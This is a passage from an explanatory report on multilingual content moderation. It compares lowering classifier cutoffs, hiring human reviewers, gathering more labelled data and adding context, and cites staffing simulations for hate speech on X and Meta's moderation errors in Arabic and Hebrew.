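A lower cutoff for students from little-known schools can equalize admission rates, but a college will still be worse at picking out the most able of them. Suppose the evidence explains 80% of the variation in skill among students from well-known schools and 50% among those from little-known schools. If the college admits anyone whose expected skill is at least one standard deviation above average, it will admit 13% of the students from well-known schools and 8% of the others. Lowering the cutoff to 0.79 standard deviations for little-known schools raises their admission rate to 13%. But the students admitted from them will average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in skill,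 compared with 1.4 for those from well-known schools.

Likewise, a separate cutoff could correct Perspective's high German scores, but not a classifier that confuses harmful and harmless posts in Tamil.

Garg and colleagues also consider what happens when some people can't supply the extra evidence. A college that requires a test gets better information about those who take it but loses good applicants who can't. A platform's choice is somewhat different because it moderates every post, with or without context. But a new account's first post has no thread or history, so a classifier that relies on context will have little additional information to use.

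### How many moderators it would take

Tonneau and colleagues used their sample of tweets to simulate the kind of human review described above. A classifier ranked tweets by a combination of how hateful they seemed and how much engagement they attracted in their first ten minutes, and moderators read from the top of the list. Each moderator read 100 tweets an hour, or 800 in an eight-hour day. Three moderators had to read each tweet, so each moderator added about 267 reviewed tweets a day.

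The researchers took staffing levels from a 2023 report by X (formerly Twitter) and assumed that 31% of moderators worked on hate speech. With that staff, moderation prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate, averaged over the six languages with published figures. It meaningfully reduced exposure in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated".

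German needed about 1,000 moderators for a large reduction in exposure, and Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Arabic also had more than nine times as many tweets, so volume alone could explain most of a tenfold difference. The classifier did rank Arabic tweets less well, but the difference in moderators isn't strong evidence that it is much worse in Arabic.

Preventing 80% of exposure to hate would cost about $21 million a year in German, roughly $66 million in English (1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue), and about $400 million across all eight languages (7.9%). Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, and that the technology is good enough to reduce it substantially.

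The German and English figures support that conclusion, although the simulation overstates how well reviewers would perform. It assumes that they act soon after a tweet appears and correctly identify the hate they read, even though the study's annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful. It also doesn't count wrongful removals. On the other hand, three readers per tweet is probably more than platforms use. With one reader per tweet, the same staff could read three times as many tweets but would make more mistakes.

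Platforms don't distribute moderators according to need. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators that platforms report for each language under the EU's Digital Services Act with the volume of posts in that language. Per post, X has 9% as many moderators for Portuguese as for English, and 7% as many for Arabic and Spanish, according to The Media Leader. Italian has about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts. YouTube, however, gives most of the languages it covers more moderators per post than English, so other platforms could do the same.

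### Reviewers who can't read the post

Human review adds information only if the reviewer understands the post. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, describes a TikTok moderator who spent his days watching videos he didn't understand. Translation only partly solves this problem. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* reports a survey in which English speakers who read translated posts judged how harmful they were differently from people who read the Mandarin originals.

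Staff can also make mistakes that affect many posts. During the 2021 crisis, an employee of a Meta contractor added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after finding the name of an armed group, the Al Aqsa Brigade, on a US Treasury list. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although it usually refers to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

Demand for reviewers also rises when they are hardest to hire. BSR found that cases rose up to tenfold on peak days in May 2021, and Meta didn't have enough Arabic and Hebrew speakers to keep up. Meta (2024) reports that it added moderators for Hebrew and improved its routing of Arabic posts after October 2023.

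### Speed, cost and who bears the errors

The remedies differ most in how soon they work and in who is harmed by the mistakes. The table lists more data twice because adding training examples and adding information about each post have different effects.

| | Time needed | Cost to the platform | TPR | FPR | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cutoff | Days | Very low | Rises at once | Rises | Authors of harmless posts |
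| Human review | Weeks to months | Grows with the number of posts | Rises as far as staffing allows | Stays low if reviewers know the dialect | Targets of posts still waiting for review, and authors whom reviewers misjudge |
| More labelled examples | Months | Mostly a single expense | Usually rises | Can rise or fall | Targets and authors, until the new model is ready |
| More information about each post | Months | Engineering and computing | Usually rises | Often stays low | Targets and authors of posts with no context |

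A lower cutoff is easiest to defend in an emergency. Meta changed its code within a week of the Hamas attack, while a better Hebrew classifier or new dialect routing would have taken far longer. If a missed threat could get someone killed, wrongly flagging several harmless posts to catch it may be acceptable. But wrongful flags harm the people who write in that language and barely affect the platform, so the platform has little reason to raise the cutoff again once the emergency is over. Setting an expiry date for the lower cutoff in advance would help.

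The harm from a wrongful flag also depends on what the platform does in response. BSR found that wrongful removals in 2021 did lasting damage because they left "strikes" on users' accounts, which reduced how many people saw their later posts. In 2023, Meta withheld strikes when its software removed copies of videos that its staff had already judged to break the rules. A platform with a low cutoff could likewise remove posts it is unsure about without penalizing the users, or hide those posts behind a warning instead.

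The argument for human review is that it adds information about the posts where the classifier needs it, and a fluent reader can often interpret a thread or a local joke better than a model can. But the work continues for as long as new posts arrive. If three people read each uncertain post, at 100 posts an hour each, review takes about 55 hours for every 100,000 posts in language B. In about 60 hours, the platform could instead label 2,000 training examples once and use the retrained classifier to screen every later post.

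More data is the cheaper choice in the long run if the classifier's errors come from too few examples, and it is necessary when there is no working classifier, as in Hebrew in 2021. A better classifier also makes reviewers more productive. Reviewers who read posts that score 20% find one harmful post in five. If the classifier could identify which of those posts have a 40% chance of being harmful, reviewers who started there would find twice as many harmful posts per hour.

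Review can supply some of that data, because every decision is a labelled example. Zhang and colleagues built their dataset in a similar way. They collected between 4,798 and 8,710 posts in each of three languages, then had people label only about 1,000 per language, mostly those a model was unsure about. A platform that removes posts without review gets no labels from those decisions and never finds out how many were wrong.

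Training on labels from a review queue can introduce errors. If reviewers misread a dialect, the next classifier will learn their mistakes, as BSR suspected had happened with Palestinian Arabic. Harmful posts are also far more common in the queue than on the platform as a whole. In language B, they make up 20% of the posts that reviewers read, compared with 0.5% of all posts. Unless the developer adds a random sample of other posts or adjusts the weights, the new classifier is likely to flag too many posts.
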